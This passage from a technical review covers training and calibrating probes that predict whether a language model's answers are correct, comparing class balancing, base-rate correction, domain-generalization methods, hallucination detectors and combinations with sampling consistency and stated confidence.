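The builder has to balance right and wrong answers within each domain to remove the shortcut. Every domain then has a base rate of 50%, and knowing the domain no longer lowers the loss. Balancing only the pool as a whole doesn't remove the shortcut. In the example, if every right answer gets the same extra weight regardless of domain, the shortcut's AUROC stays at 0.75.

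One way to balance a domain is to discard answers from the larger class. Another is to keep every answer and weight the classes in the loss. If π is the fraction of the domain's answers that are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of 1/(2π) and each wrong answer a weight of 1/(2(1 − π)). Unequal weights make the fit less precise, roughly as if the n answers were only 4π(1 − π)n equally weighted ones. For 1,000 graded answers, the two methods compare as follows:

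| Base rate | Answers left after discarding | Weight of a right answer | Weight of a wrong answer | Effective number of answers with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 600 | 1.67 | 0.71 | 840 |
| 80% | 400 | 0.63 | 2.50 | 640 |
| 95% | 100 | 0.53 | 10.00 | 190 |

Weighting makes better use of the data, but it also magnifies grading errors. When 95% of answers are marked right, one right answer that the grader marks wrong counts as much as 19 answers marked right. At high base rates, such errors can make up much of the class labelled wrong, as with the TruthfulQA judge. The builder should therefore audit that class before giving it large weights, or replace the dataset with a harder one.

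Balancing labels doesn't remove every shortcut, because topics within a domain can have their own base rates and some cues separate the two classes in only one dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* gives an example of the second problem in detecting malicious prompts. One of its datasets is half malicious and half harmless, so recognizing the dataset doesn't help a classifier predict the label. Even so, a classifier trained partly on that dataset was right on 94.5% of the dataset's test prompts, compared with 69.1% for a classifier trained without it.

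### Choosing questions of middling difficulty

Dataset builders who sample several answers per question can keep only the questions that the target model gets right about half the time. This evens out difficulty within domains as well as between them. A predictor that sees the answers then has to judge the answers themselves, because the question alone is little help in predicting whether they are right.

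The main drawback of balancing is that it leaves less usable data. In the agent records that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, only 22% to 41% of model-task pairs included both a success and a failure. That share rises with the number of attempts. A model that has a 90% chance of succeeding at a task has a 27% chance of producing both outcomes in three attempts and a 65% chance in ten.

A few samples are also a poor guide to which questions a model answers correctly about half the time. Bulut took 148 cases in which a model had succeeded in one to three of four attempts, and ran four more attempts on each. Only 55 of the cases ended with three to five successes out of eight.

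This remedy is wrong for a predictor that sees only the question. If the model has about a 50% chance on every question, there is no variation for P(IK) to predict. The remedy is also risky for triage, because many real questions are easy or hopeless, and a predictor trained only on questions of middling difficulty would have to extrapolate to them.

### Restoring the probabilities

A predictor trained on balanced data gives the probability that an answer is right in a world where half of all answers are right. Its scores will be too low in a domain where the model does well and too high where it does badly. Bayes' rule gives the correction. The odds that an answer is right equal the odds set by the base rate multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the score, and only the base rate needs replacing. In log-odds, where logit(p) = log[p/(1 − p)],

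logit(corrected) = logit(score) + logit(target base rate) − logit(training base rate)

For example, a score of 0.60 has odds of 1.5. If the training base rate was 50% and 80% of answers are right in the target domain, the odds become 1.5 × 4 = 6, and the corrected probability is 6/7, or about 0.86. In a domain where 30% of answers are right, the same score becomes 0.39. If the builder used class weights, the formula uses the weighted training base rate.

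Like other recalibration, the correction preserves the ranking of answers within a domain. It can change the ranking across domains because it restores the base-rate information that balancing removed. The builder supplies this information as a number for each domain, so the predictor no longer has to infer it from what the question looks like.

The formula assumes that the predictor was calibrated on its balanced training mix. It also assumes label shift, meaning that the proportions of right and wrong answers differ between the two domains, but the distribution of scores within each group does not. This second assumption can easily fail, for example if wrong answers to competition problems look more convincing than wrong answers to primary-school sums.

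About 100 labelled answers from the target domain are enough for a rough check.

1. Estimate the base rate. If 80 of the 100 answers are right, the 95% interval is about 72% to 88%, and a score of 0.60 could correspond to anything from 0.79 to 0.92.
2. Compare the average score of the right answers with the average for right answers in the balanced source data, then do the same for the wrong answers. If scores within a class have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 20 wrong answers has a standard error of about 0.045. A rise from 0.35 to 0.55 would be clear evidence against the assumption, but a rise to 0.40 would not.
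3. Compare the AUROC in the two domains. It should be the same if the assumption holds.

The third check can't confirm the assumption by itself, because AUROC also stays the same when every score rises by the same amount. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports a mildly encouraging result within one dataset. Across the five difficulty levels of MATH and three target models, error rates ranged from 3.7% to 74.8%, while the AUROC of the paper's probe barely changed.

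If the checks fail, the builder can use the same 100 labels for ordinary recalibration. Without labels from the new domain, the builder doesn't know the base rate either, and can still use the scores to rank answers but shouldn't present them as probabilities.

### How recent probes weight the classes

Zhang and colleagues trained probes to judge whether the intermediate answers that reasoning models reach before their final one are right. They multiplied the loss on right answers by wα, where w is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. The factor w gives the two classes equal total weight, and α then sets the ratio of right to wrong, so the weighted base rate is α/(1 + α) whatever the share of right answers in the data. They tried eight values of α, from 0.3 to 3, and chose among the probes mainly by accuracy on validation data. These are the choices for an 8-billion-parameter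 Llama model.

| Dataset | Right answers in training data | Chosen α | Weighted base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71% | 3.0 | 75% |
| MATH | 77% | 2.0 | 67% |
| KnowLogic (logic puzzles) | 44% | 0.7 | 41% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 35% | 0.3 | 23% |

The search largely undid the balancing. In the other four models with published base rates, too, α was 2 or 3 on GSM8K and MATH and, with one exception, at most 1 on the other two datasets. This is expected, because a probe that has learned the natural base rate does better on validation data with the natural mix of answers. It probably also helps explain why the probes were well calibrated on their own datasets. A builder who wants balanced training should fix the weights in advance or choose them by performance on withheld datasets.

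The poor calibration on transfer in the same experiment looks like a base-rate problem. The KnowLogic probe ranked AIME answers as well as a probe trained on AIME, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.80, but it was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.31 against 0.10. The accuracy, precision and recall reported for the AIME test imply that only about 12% of its answers were right, far below the 41% the KnowLogic probe had in effect trained on. That difference alone could account for most of the calibration error, but Zhang and colleagues did not try the correction. The test also had only 30 problems, so the close match in AUROC may be partly luck.

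Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, trained a probe to find factual errors in single steps of medical reasoning. Errors made up 26% of the training steps, and a weight of 3 on the error class made the two classes count about equally. They report that results were robust for weights from 2 to 5 but give no figures. This is believable for AUROC but harder to believe for decisions at their fixed threshold of 0.5, because a step with a 25% chance of error would score about 0.40 with a weight of 2 and 0.63 with a weight of 5.

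### Evidence from held-out data

There is little direct evidence on how these weights affect transfer in correctness prediction. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested several schemes for its malicious-prompt classifiers and measured the change in overall performance on held-out datasets.

| Scheme | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Each dataset counts equally (weights of 1/n) | −1.0 |
| Weights of 1/√n | −0.5 |
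| Each category of attack counts equally | −0.8 |
| Classes balanced within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Classes balanced over the whole pool | −0.1 |

None of the schemes helped, but the experiment was a poor test of balancing within datasets. Eleven of its 17 datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, and no weighting can balance a dataset with only one class. The standard setup already balanced the classes over the whole pool and capped most datasets at 10,000 examples, so there was less imbalance to fix. Equal weighting also gave a dataset of 400 prompts as much influence as one of 15,000. Most correctness datasets contain both right and wrong answers, so balancing could work better on them.

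In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training data from 0% to 100% and tested how well various methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. Two kinds of probe that train without labels did as well or better with only incorrect solutions as with a balanced set, which surprised the researchers. The same probes did significantly worse with only correct solutions.

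These probes are trained without labels, so they can't learn a base rate the way an ordinary predictor does, and the result is only weak evidence about class weights. It does suggest that too many correct answers may be more harmful than too many incorrect ones. A strong target model tends to produce that imbalance on an easy dataset.

With so little published evidence, a builder should run the comparison on their own data. For the six-dataset plan, this means repeating the held-out runs with natural proportions, with equal dataset sizes, and with equal sizes plus class weights within each dataset, while keeping the total number of examples the same. The extra runs take little compute for a linear probe. If the three versions have similar AUROCs on the held-out datasets, the third is the safest choice, because learning each dataset's base rate no longer lowers the training loss. A more elaborate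 option is to keep adjusting the weights during training to lower the loss on the domain where it is highest.

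## Simple pooling compared with domain-generalization methods

Domain-generalization methods use domain labels during training to prepare a predictor for domains it hasn't seen. Here the domain label is the name of the source dataset. One such method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), raises the weight of whichever domain has the highest loss. Pooling ignores the label, except when the builder uses it to set balancing weights in advance.

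### What each method optimizes

Let R₁, …, Rₖ be the predictor's average losses on k training domains. With domains of equal size, pooling minimizes their mean. Group DRO minimizes the largest:

max(R₁, …, Rₖ)

This method is meant to address predictors that do well on average but fail in one domain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that it protects only domains in the training set. The loss on a small domain is also noisy and easy to overfit.

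Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) adds a penalty for unequal losses:

mean(R₁, …, Rₖ) + β × variance(R₁, …, Rₖ)

If a predictor does equally well on all its training domains, the hope is that it relies on a pattern that also holds in new domains.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) targets cues whose link to correctness changes between domains. It looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best possible one in every domain. The usual version checks this by multiplying the predictor's log-odds by a number w and asking whether any domain would prefer a w other than 1:

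R₁ + … + Rₖ + λ × [(dR₁/dw)² + … + (dRₖ/dw)²], with the derivatives taken at w = 1

If the scores are underconfident in one domain and overconfident in another, the derivatives are not zero and the penalty grows. With λ = 0, the method is pooling. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes the other extreme, in which an infinite λ enforces the condition strictly.

Feature alignment methods address features that are distributed differently in different domains. CORAL, for example, penalizes differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the learned features. Adversarial training (DANN) has the same aim. It trains a second classifier to predict the domain from the features, and trains the features to make that prediction fail. A linear probe on frozen activations has no learned features to align, so the builder would have to add a trainable layer before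 the probe to use these methods. Group DRO, V-REx and IRM can be applied to a linear probe directly.

All these methods need at least two training domains. *Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration* (2024) left IRM out of its chest X-ray experiment because there was only one training site.

### A toy case with an unreliable cue

Suppose half the answers in each of two training domains are right, and the predictor has two yes-or-no cues. The stable cue matches the label 75% of the time in every domain. The other cue, such as whether the answer is short, matches it 90% of the time in domain 1 and 80% in domain 2. The cues are independent given whether the answer is right.

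The best log-odds weight for a cue that matches the label with probability p is ln[p/(1 − p)]. The stable cue gets a weight of 1.10. The length cue matches 85% of the time in the pooled data and gets 1.73, so the pooled predictor follows length whenever the two cues disagree. The pooled predictor's AUROC in a test domain is 1.5m − 0.5m², where m is the fraction of the time that length matches the label in that domain.

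| Test domain | Length matches label | AUROC with pooling | AUROC with stable cue only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Domain 2 | 80% | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| New domain, length uninformative | 50% | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New domain, length reversed | 10% | 0.15 | 0.75 |

IRM drops the length cue because the cue's best weight is 2.20 in domain 1 and 1.39 in domain 2, so no predictor that uses it can be optimal in both. V-REx also drops it if β is large enough. Using the stable cue alone gives a loss of 0.56 in both domains, which is worse than the pooled predictor's losses of 0.29 and 0.42.

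Group DRO keeps the length cue because domain 2 has the higher loss, and giving length the weight that suits domain 2 lowers that loss. Alignment has almost no difference between the domains to remove, since each cue is present in half the answers in both, and a classifier with both cues could identify the domain only 52.5% of the time.

Dropping the length cue is also risky. By the formula, pooling has the higher AUROC as long as length matches the label more than about 63% of the time in the new domain. Invariance does better only if the cue becomes much weaker or reverses, and the builder usually can't know in advance whether it will.

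The toy case has the same cue strengths as Colored MNIST, where color matches the digit's label 90%, 80% or 10% of the time, depending on the domain, and shape alone could give about 75% accuracy. In practice, the methods didn't find the stable cue. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that accuracy on the reversed domain was 21.1% for pooling, 21.5% for IRM, 21.2% for group DRO and 20.3% for V-REx, all far below chance. The paper's own method reached 59.9%.

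IRM did change the outcome in a text-classification experiment. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) trained classifiers on text in which an actor cue was correlated with the label.

| Test text | Pooling | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Cue agrees with label | 0.870 | 0.726 |
| No cue | 0.759 | 0.716 |
| Cue contradicts label | 0.574 | 0.671 |

The average accuracy over the three kinds of text was 0.734 for pooling and 0.704 for IRM. With a penalty one tenth as strong, IRM's overall accuracy was 0.745, so which method scored higher depended on the penalty weight λ.

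### Domains that really differ in difficulty

Alignment and adversarial training can remove information that a correctness predictor needs. In the earlier example, the target model gets 80 of 100 answers right in domain A and 30 of 100 in domain B. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, any yes-or-no predictor built on them must accept the same number of answers, t, in each. It then makes at least |80 − t| mistakes in A and at least |30 − t| in B, for a total of at least 50. The aligned predictor would therefore misjudge at least a quarter of the 200 answers, even if the original activations separated right from wrong answers perfectly.

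Class-conditional alignment avoids this by matching correct answers across domains separately from incorrect ones. Balancing the two classes within each domain before aligning has a similar effect. Alignment can do more harm to a predictor that is given only the question, because the difference in difficulty between domains is part of what it should predict.

V-REx and group DRO have a related problem. Suppose the target model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in one domain and a 50% chance in another. A perfect P(IK) has a cross-entropy of 0.33 in the first and 0.69 in the second. V-REx penalizes this gap, although the predictor can close it only by getting worse on the first domain. Group DRO concentrates training on the second domain, although the predictor can't improve there.

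Careless grading causes the same problem because it also raises the lowest loss a predictor can reach. *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (2024) added noise to some training domains and found that, of the methods it compared, only its own handled them well. The labels are therefore worth auditing before trying group DRO, because otherwise the worst-graded dataset may dominate training.

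### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, the test suite used in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, because papers on domain-generalization methods had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. They ran pooling and eight other methods on seven image-classification datasets, withholding each domain in turn. They drew 20 random settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The first release of DomainBed did not include V-REx.

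These results use settings chosen on validation data from the training domains. The last two columns give each method's difference from pooling, in percentage points, on single datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 67.0% | | |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| DANN | 66.4% | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| IRM | 66.0% | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 0.1 | 7.5 |

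No method beat pooling by more than one point on average, under any of the three ways of choosing settings. Pooling also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make that comparison. They credit this to a larger network, image augmentation and careful tuning, none of which uses domain labels.

On Colored MNIST, IRM gained the most from test-domain tuning, scoring 70.2% against 58.5% for pooling. When the researchers chose settings on the training domains instead, IRM scored 51.8% and pooling scored 52.0%. An invariant solution may exist, but with the training data alone, the researchers didn't find the λ that produces it.

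One result counts against the advice to choose settings by withholding training domains. Pooling averaged 63.8% with this method, 3.2 points lower than with ordinary validation. Most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST, which has only three domains, so withholding one for testing and one for validation leaves only one for training. On the other six datasets, the average difference was 0.8 points. Withholding domains for validation is safer with many source datasets than with three or four.

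Later work has mostly agreed with DomainBed. In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) derived a bound on error in unseen domains that depends on the predictor's complexity. They argue that the success of most methods depends on how they trade training error against complexity, and they recommend pooling with regularization, tuned by leaving one domain out. For a linear probe, this means carefully tuning the penalty on large weights before trying anything else.

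*EMGBench* (2024) found that IRM and CORAL performed about as well as ordinary training on recordings of muscle signals. In an image comparison, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reported average accuracies of 78.6% for pooling, 79.6% for CORAL, 79.1% for IRM, 77.9% for group DRO and 75.2% for DANN. Group DRO is designed to protect the worst training domain, but its accuracy on its worst held-out domain was 70.0%, lower than pooling's 71.1%.

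### The missing test on correctness predictors

No one appears to have compared Group DRO, IRM, V-REx or adversarial training with pooling for correctness predictors. DomainBed's finding may not carry over to these predictors. Its networks trained on pooled data had millions of weights and learned their own features, whereas a probe uses features from a frozen model. Correctness datasets also differ from one another in base rate and grading much more than datasets of photographs and sketches of the same objects do.

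The nearest case is the detector in *TruthPrInt* (Duan, Kong and colleagues, 2025) for models that describe images. It predicts from a model's activations whether the next object the model names is missing from the picture. To align the training and test data, the method finds the main directions of variation in the activations from each, then maps one set of directions onto the other. The aligned detector transferred better to new models and images than one using raw activations. But the method needs unlabelled activations from the test domain, and the comparison was with a detector trained on a single source.

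The six-dataset plan could settle, with little compute, whether domain-generalization methods beat simple pooling. Each source dataset would count as a domain, and pooling, group DRO, IRM, V-REx, CORAL and DANN would all use the same stored activations, graded examples and small trainable layer. Each method, including pooling, should get 20 candidate settings, as in DomainBed, and the builder should repeat everything three times. Choosing among the settings for the nine held-out runs takes 36 fits per setting, so the total for six methods and three repeats is about 13,000 small fits.

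The main result would be each method's AUROC minus pooling's on each held-out dataset, reported with Brier scores. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) took a similar approach with images, measuring both calibration and accuracy over 540 runs of five methods.

Six datasets may be too few to detect small differences from pooling. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.02, the 95% interval for their average is about ±0.021 with six datasets and ±0.013 with twelve. The family-withheld runs are especially weak because withholding a second family to choose settings leaves only two similar datasets for training. More families would help IRM and V-REx in particular because they learn from the differences between domains.

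The builder should also repeat the experiment with a planted cue, such as a harmless tag that mostly accompanies right answers in the source datasets and wrong answers in the test dataset. If IRM beats pooling there but not on the ordinary data, its implementation works and the real datasets lack a cue it can remove. If IRM doesn't beat pooling on either, the experiment provides little evidence about real cues.

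### Detectors that change the features

Other researchers have kept the ordinary loss and looked for features that indicate correctness in the same way in every domain. They usually compare their methods with SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on the target model's activations at the end of an answer.

*ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures how each layer updates a token's activations. Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward part, which draws on what the model learned in training. The method compares how much the token attends to each token in the context with how strongly the update points toward that token's activations. Attention explains most of the update when the two patterns match, and the feed-forward part contributes more when they diverge. Averaging the divergence over tokens gives one number per layer, and a network with fewer than 16,000 parameters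 turns these numbers into a prediction. When the method was trained on one dataset and tested on another, its AUROC fell by 8.61% on average, slightly less than the 10.18% for SAPLMA.

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty inside the model. It takes the attention output, the feed-forward output and the running total at every layer, and uses the model's own final step to convert each into a probability p for every token in the vocabulary. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p log p, is zero if one token has all the probability and large if many tokens share it. A model with 28 layers yields 84 entropies, which are the input to a small network. The idea is that different parts of the model settle on an answer sooner when the answer is right.

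They trained on each of four question-answering datasets and tested on all four.

| Detector | AUROC on the training dataset | AUROC on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| TriLens | 0.907 | 0.848 |
| ICR probe | 0.825 | 0.738 |
| SAPLMA | 0.778 | 0.678 |

TriLens leads the ICR probe by 0.110 on new datasets and by 0.082 on familiar ones. Most of the improvement therefore comes from better detection in general, and a smaller part comes from better transfer. Two of the datasets, HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0, came with ready-made labels that don't mark the target model's own mistakes, so entropy could partly be detecting unlikely text.

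SpikeScore uses the conversation after the answer. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, keep asking the model follow-up questions until the dialogue has 20 replies, counting the original answer. A SAPLMA detector gives each reply an error score S, and SpikeScore is the sharpest bend in the sequence, the largest value of

|Sₖ₊₁ − 2Sₖ + Sₖ₋₁|

Scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3 have a sharpest bend of 1.2, while 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.35 have no bend. Deng and colleagues found on all six of their datasets that models tend to contradict or correct themselves more abruptly after a wrong answer.

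SpikeScore was trained on one dataset and tested on the other five. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.79 across the four target models, compared with 0.57 to 0.58 for SAPLMA alone. Its lead over the ICR probe was only 0.001 to 0.044. The choice of training dataset affected AUROC more than the choice between those two methods. For Llama 3.1 8B, SpikeScore averaged 0.858 on the other datasets after training on CoQA, a set of conversations about passages, but 0.745 after training on CommonsenseQA. SpikeScore also needs 19 extra replies per answer, which is a lot of computation for triage.

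LaaB, the method in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, trains two detectors together. The first uses a language model's activations to predict whether its answer is right. The model also outputs a yes-or-no judgement of its answer, and the second detector predicts whether that judgement is right. Training penalizes disagreement between the two predictions. For example, if the model judges its answer wrong and the second detector gives that judgement a 90% probability of being right, the first should give the answer about a 10% probability of being right. Only the first detector runs after training, so there is no extra computation per answer.

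LaaB's leave-one-dataset-out results are more directly relevant to pooling because its baselines were trained on pooled data. These are the changes in macro-F1 points from adding LaaB to three detectors that use different signals from the same Llama model.

| Base detector | TriviaQA | MMLU | Natural Questions | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (activations) | +4.3 | +3.1 | +2.6 | +2.8 |
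| Logits Lens (token probabilities by layer) | +0.1 | −1.6 | +3.8 | +1.1 |
| Lookback Lens (attention) | −1.5 | +3.6 | +2.6 | +1.7 |

The gains over pooled SAPLMA are consistent, but the other two detectors each got worse on one dataset. Macro-F1 also depends on the threshold, so some of the gain could come from a better threshold rather than a better ranking.

*When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) also trained all its detectors on the same pool of TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions. Its method splits an answer's representation into parts parallel and perpendicular to the question's representation. A detector trained on the perpendicular part had the highest AUROC on the biomedical dataset BioASQ for all four target models, though a single held-out dataset is a narrow test.

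The transfer results for SpikeScore, TriLens and the ICR probe don't show that any of them beats good pooling, because every trained detector in those comparisons learned from a single dataset. SAPLMA, with an AUROC of 0.57, is a weak baseline that scores below several methods that need no training. In the 49-dataset study, pooling raised a probe's accuracy on unseen tasks by about 15 points without any new features, so pooling might close much of the gap between SAPLMA and these three methods.

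The two approaches can also be combined. A single TriLens probe trained on all four datasets had an average AUROC of 0.895 on new questions from them, only 1.4 points below separate probes for each dataset. Nobody has published a test of such a probe on a dataset left out of its training. A builder could run this test by training probes on raw activations and on TriLens features, using either one dataset or all but one for each, with the same total number of examples. If the features help only when training on one dataset, pooling has made them unnecessary. TriLens is the easiest of these detectors to try first because it needs one pass through the model and no extra replies.

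## Combining probes, repeated sampling and stated confidence

TriLens and similar detectors change what a predictor extracts from the model's activations. Another approach is to keep an ordinary probe and add other evidence, such as how much the model's answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly, and how confident it says it is.

| Signal | What the builder needs | Extra cost per answer | Main weakness |
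|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations and graded examples | Almost none | Can learn quirks of its training datasets |
| Sampling consistency | The text of the answers | Often 5 to 15 more answers | Samples can agree on a wrong answer |
| Stated confidence | A prompt | One short reply | Changes with the wording of the prompt |

Token probabilities and P(True) are also cheap if the builder can see the model's output probabilities.

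### Semantic entropy on five answers

The simplest measure of sampling consistency is the share of samples that match the answer under review. Suppose a model is asked when A. A. Milne was born and gives five answers: "1882", "in 1882", "He was born in 1882", "1892" and "1880". Exact matching treats all five as different. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so it counts the first three as the same answer.

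1. Compare the answers in pairs. A natural language inference model, which judges whether one text implies another, checks each pair in both directions. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
2. Count the groups. Here they contain three, one and one answers, so their shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.
3. Compute the entropy, −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95. It would be 0 if all five agreed and ln 5 = 1.61 if all five differed.
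4. Turn it into a confidence score between 0 and 1. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, use one minus the entropy divided by its maximum, which is 1 − 0.95/1.61 = 0.41.

With five samples, the entropy can take only seven different values, so many questions will tie. It is also the same for every answer to a question. "1882" and "1892" both get 0.41 here, although three samples support the first and only one supports the second. The share of samples that agree with an answer is more useful for judging that answer.

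### How each signal fails

Sampling fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. If all five samples had been "1892", the confidence score would have been 1. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Hamidieh and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.59 for GPT-4o's sampling consistency and 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Comparing the answers with those of other models raised the figures to 0.70 and 0.58.

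Their score adds the disagreement among the target model's own answers to its extra disagreement with a group of models:

(1 − self-similarity) + (self-similarity − similarity to the group) = 1 − similarity to the group

Because self-similarity cancels out, the method in effect measures a model's agreement with the group instead of its agreement with itself. With five open models, two samples from each gave an average AUROC 0.15 higher on HotpotQA and 0.14 higher on CoQA than ten samples from the target model alone. The gains were smaller on TruthfulQA and on long scientific papers, where a question can have several good answers.

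Stated confidence can change greatly with the format of the request. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels, and for a choice between answering and passing under a scoring rule. The rank correlations between formats were 0.25, 0.13 and −0.07, all below the 0.60 they had set in advance as the minimum for a stable measure. About 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on 27% of those same questions.

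A probe may rely on the wording of the questions. The same study trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model's ten sampled answers would vary in meaning. On factual questions, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.88 at the best layer, but a classifier that only counted the question's words averaged 0.81.

### How much a second signal can add

Suppose two signals are equally good. Each has normally distributed scores with the same spread for right and wrong answers, and the two averages are d standard deviations apart. Then

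AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With d = 1, the AUROC is 0.76.

Averaging the two signals leaves the gap between right and wrong answers at 1. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the variance of the average is (1 + ρ)/2, and the formula becomes

combined AUROC = Φ(1/√(1 + ρ))

With independent errors (ρ = 0), this is Φ(1), or 0.84. With ρ = 0.8, it is Φ(0.745), or 0.77, so the second signal adds almost nothing.

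The correlation has to be measured separately among right answers and among wrong ones. Two useful signals both rise when an answer is right, so they correlate even if their errors are independent. In this example, with half the answers right, the overall correlation would be 0.2. Pooling tasks of different difficulty inflates it much more. The overall correlation between stated confidence and the probe scores in the Qwen study rose from 0.09 to 0.83 after Ghosh and colleagues calibrated each signal separately for every combination of model and task. They attribute most of the increase to differences in difficulty.

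A weak signal adds little to a probe, even if the two are independent. Stated confidence with an AUROC of 0.57, as in the experiment by Alves and Vermeersch, would raise a probe's AUROC from 0.76 to only about 0.77.

### Measured comparisons

The Qwen study tested five models on each of six question sets drawn from PopQA, SimpleQA, GSM8K and MATH, for a total of 30 experimental cells. Its main comparison uses resolution. After the predictions are sorted into bins, resolution is the squared difference between each bin's accuracy and the overall base rate, averaged over all predictions. A signal that gives every question the same score has a resolution of zero, even if it is well calibrated. The Brier score is approximately the squared calibration error averaged over bins, minus the resolution, plus a constant set by the base rate.

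| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling consistency (10 answers) | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Sampling had about twice the resolution of stated confidence but used about ten times as much compute. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE because its calibrated scores stayed close to the base rate. The probe's result is arguably more useful to someone building a system. Always guessing the base rate of 28% would give a Brier score of 0.202, and the probe achieved about 89% of sampling's improvement over that score before the model had written an answer and without training on correctness labels.

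These figures come from only 842 questions in 10 of the 30 cells, because the others lacked at least one of the signals. Calibrating each cell separately also builds differences in difficulty between cells into every signal, and these differences account for some of the resolution. Sampling's advantage over stated confidence within a cell is therefore probably more than twofold.

Other studies also find that the value of stated confidence depends on the model. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared it with classifiers trained on the internals of six models. On TriviaQA, stated confidence predicted correctness with 63% accuracy for Llama 2 7B, compared with 62% for always guessing the more common label and 78% for the best classifier. For Llama 3 8B, stated confidence reached 79% and the same kind of classifier reached 78%.

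Two signals can be weakly correlated and still add little to each other when combined. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026) compared token probabilities with two formats of stated confidence in four models that answered without reasoning first. Confidence stated as one of ten labels had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.39 with the token probabilities. When a logistic regression used all the signals to predict correctness, token probabilities alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what it explained, while the stated measures typically added about 2% that the other signals did not provide.

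Kumaran then removed the part of the label-based confidence that token probabilities could predict. What remained was no better than guessing at predicting whether an answer was correct (average AUROC 0.47), but it did partly predict whether the model would later withhold its answer (0.66).

For models that reason before answering, however, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than token probabilities in four of seven comparisons, including 0.70 against 0.54 for Qwen3 235B on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro. After a long chain of reasoning, a model may assign very high probability to its final tokens whether or not the reasoning was sound. Stated confidence is therefore worth testing on reasoning models.

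In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (April 2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues combined stated confidence with token probabilities and compared them with a probe. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions, stated its confidence, and then judged whether each answer was right. Token probabilities predicted that judgement with an AUROC of 0.67, and adding stated confidence raised the AUROC to 0.83. A probe on the token just after the answer reached 0.99, compared with 0.91 for the best combination of signals that didn't use activations. When the model replaced a wrong answer, the probe also weakly predicted whether the new one would be right (0.61), while the other signals did no better than chance.

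The activations clearly contain information that the model does not state. But the main prediction target was the model's assessment of its own answer, and the model accepted 68% of its wrong answers. As in Lu's experiment, predicting that assessment more accurately does not necessarily improve error detection.

A probe on the token just after the answer may also make stated confidence redundant. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that Gemma forms its confidence at that token, before it is asked to state it. When they copied the token's activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the model stated less confidence in its answer to the second. In the April study, the probe's score correlated at 0.60 with stated confidence and 0.21 with token probabilities. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites Miao and Ungar's finding that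 the directions for accuracy and stated confidence are nearly perpendicular, but the correlation between the scores is a better guide than the angle between the directions, as it is when comparing source datasets.

### Fitting the combiner

The builder first puts the scores on a common scale. Each should rise with the chance that the answer is right, so entropy has to change sign. Subtracting each score's training mean and dividing by its standard deviation makes the weights comparable. A logistic regression then computes

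p = σ(b + w₁ × probe + w₂ × sampling + w₃ × stated)

Logistic regression gives each signal the same weight for every answer, which may be too simple. Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement with other models separated right from wrong answers best when the target model's own samples agreed. A small tree model can adjust the weights to the answer, for example by giving the probe more weight when all the samples match. But it can also learn to recognize a dataset from its typical combination of scores, so logistic regression is safer when there are only a few source datasets.

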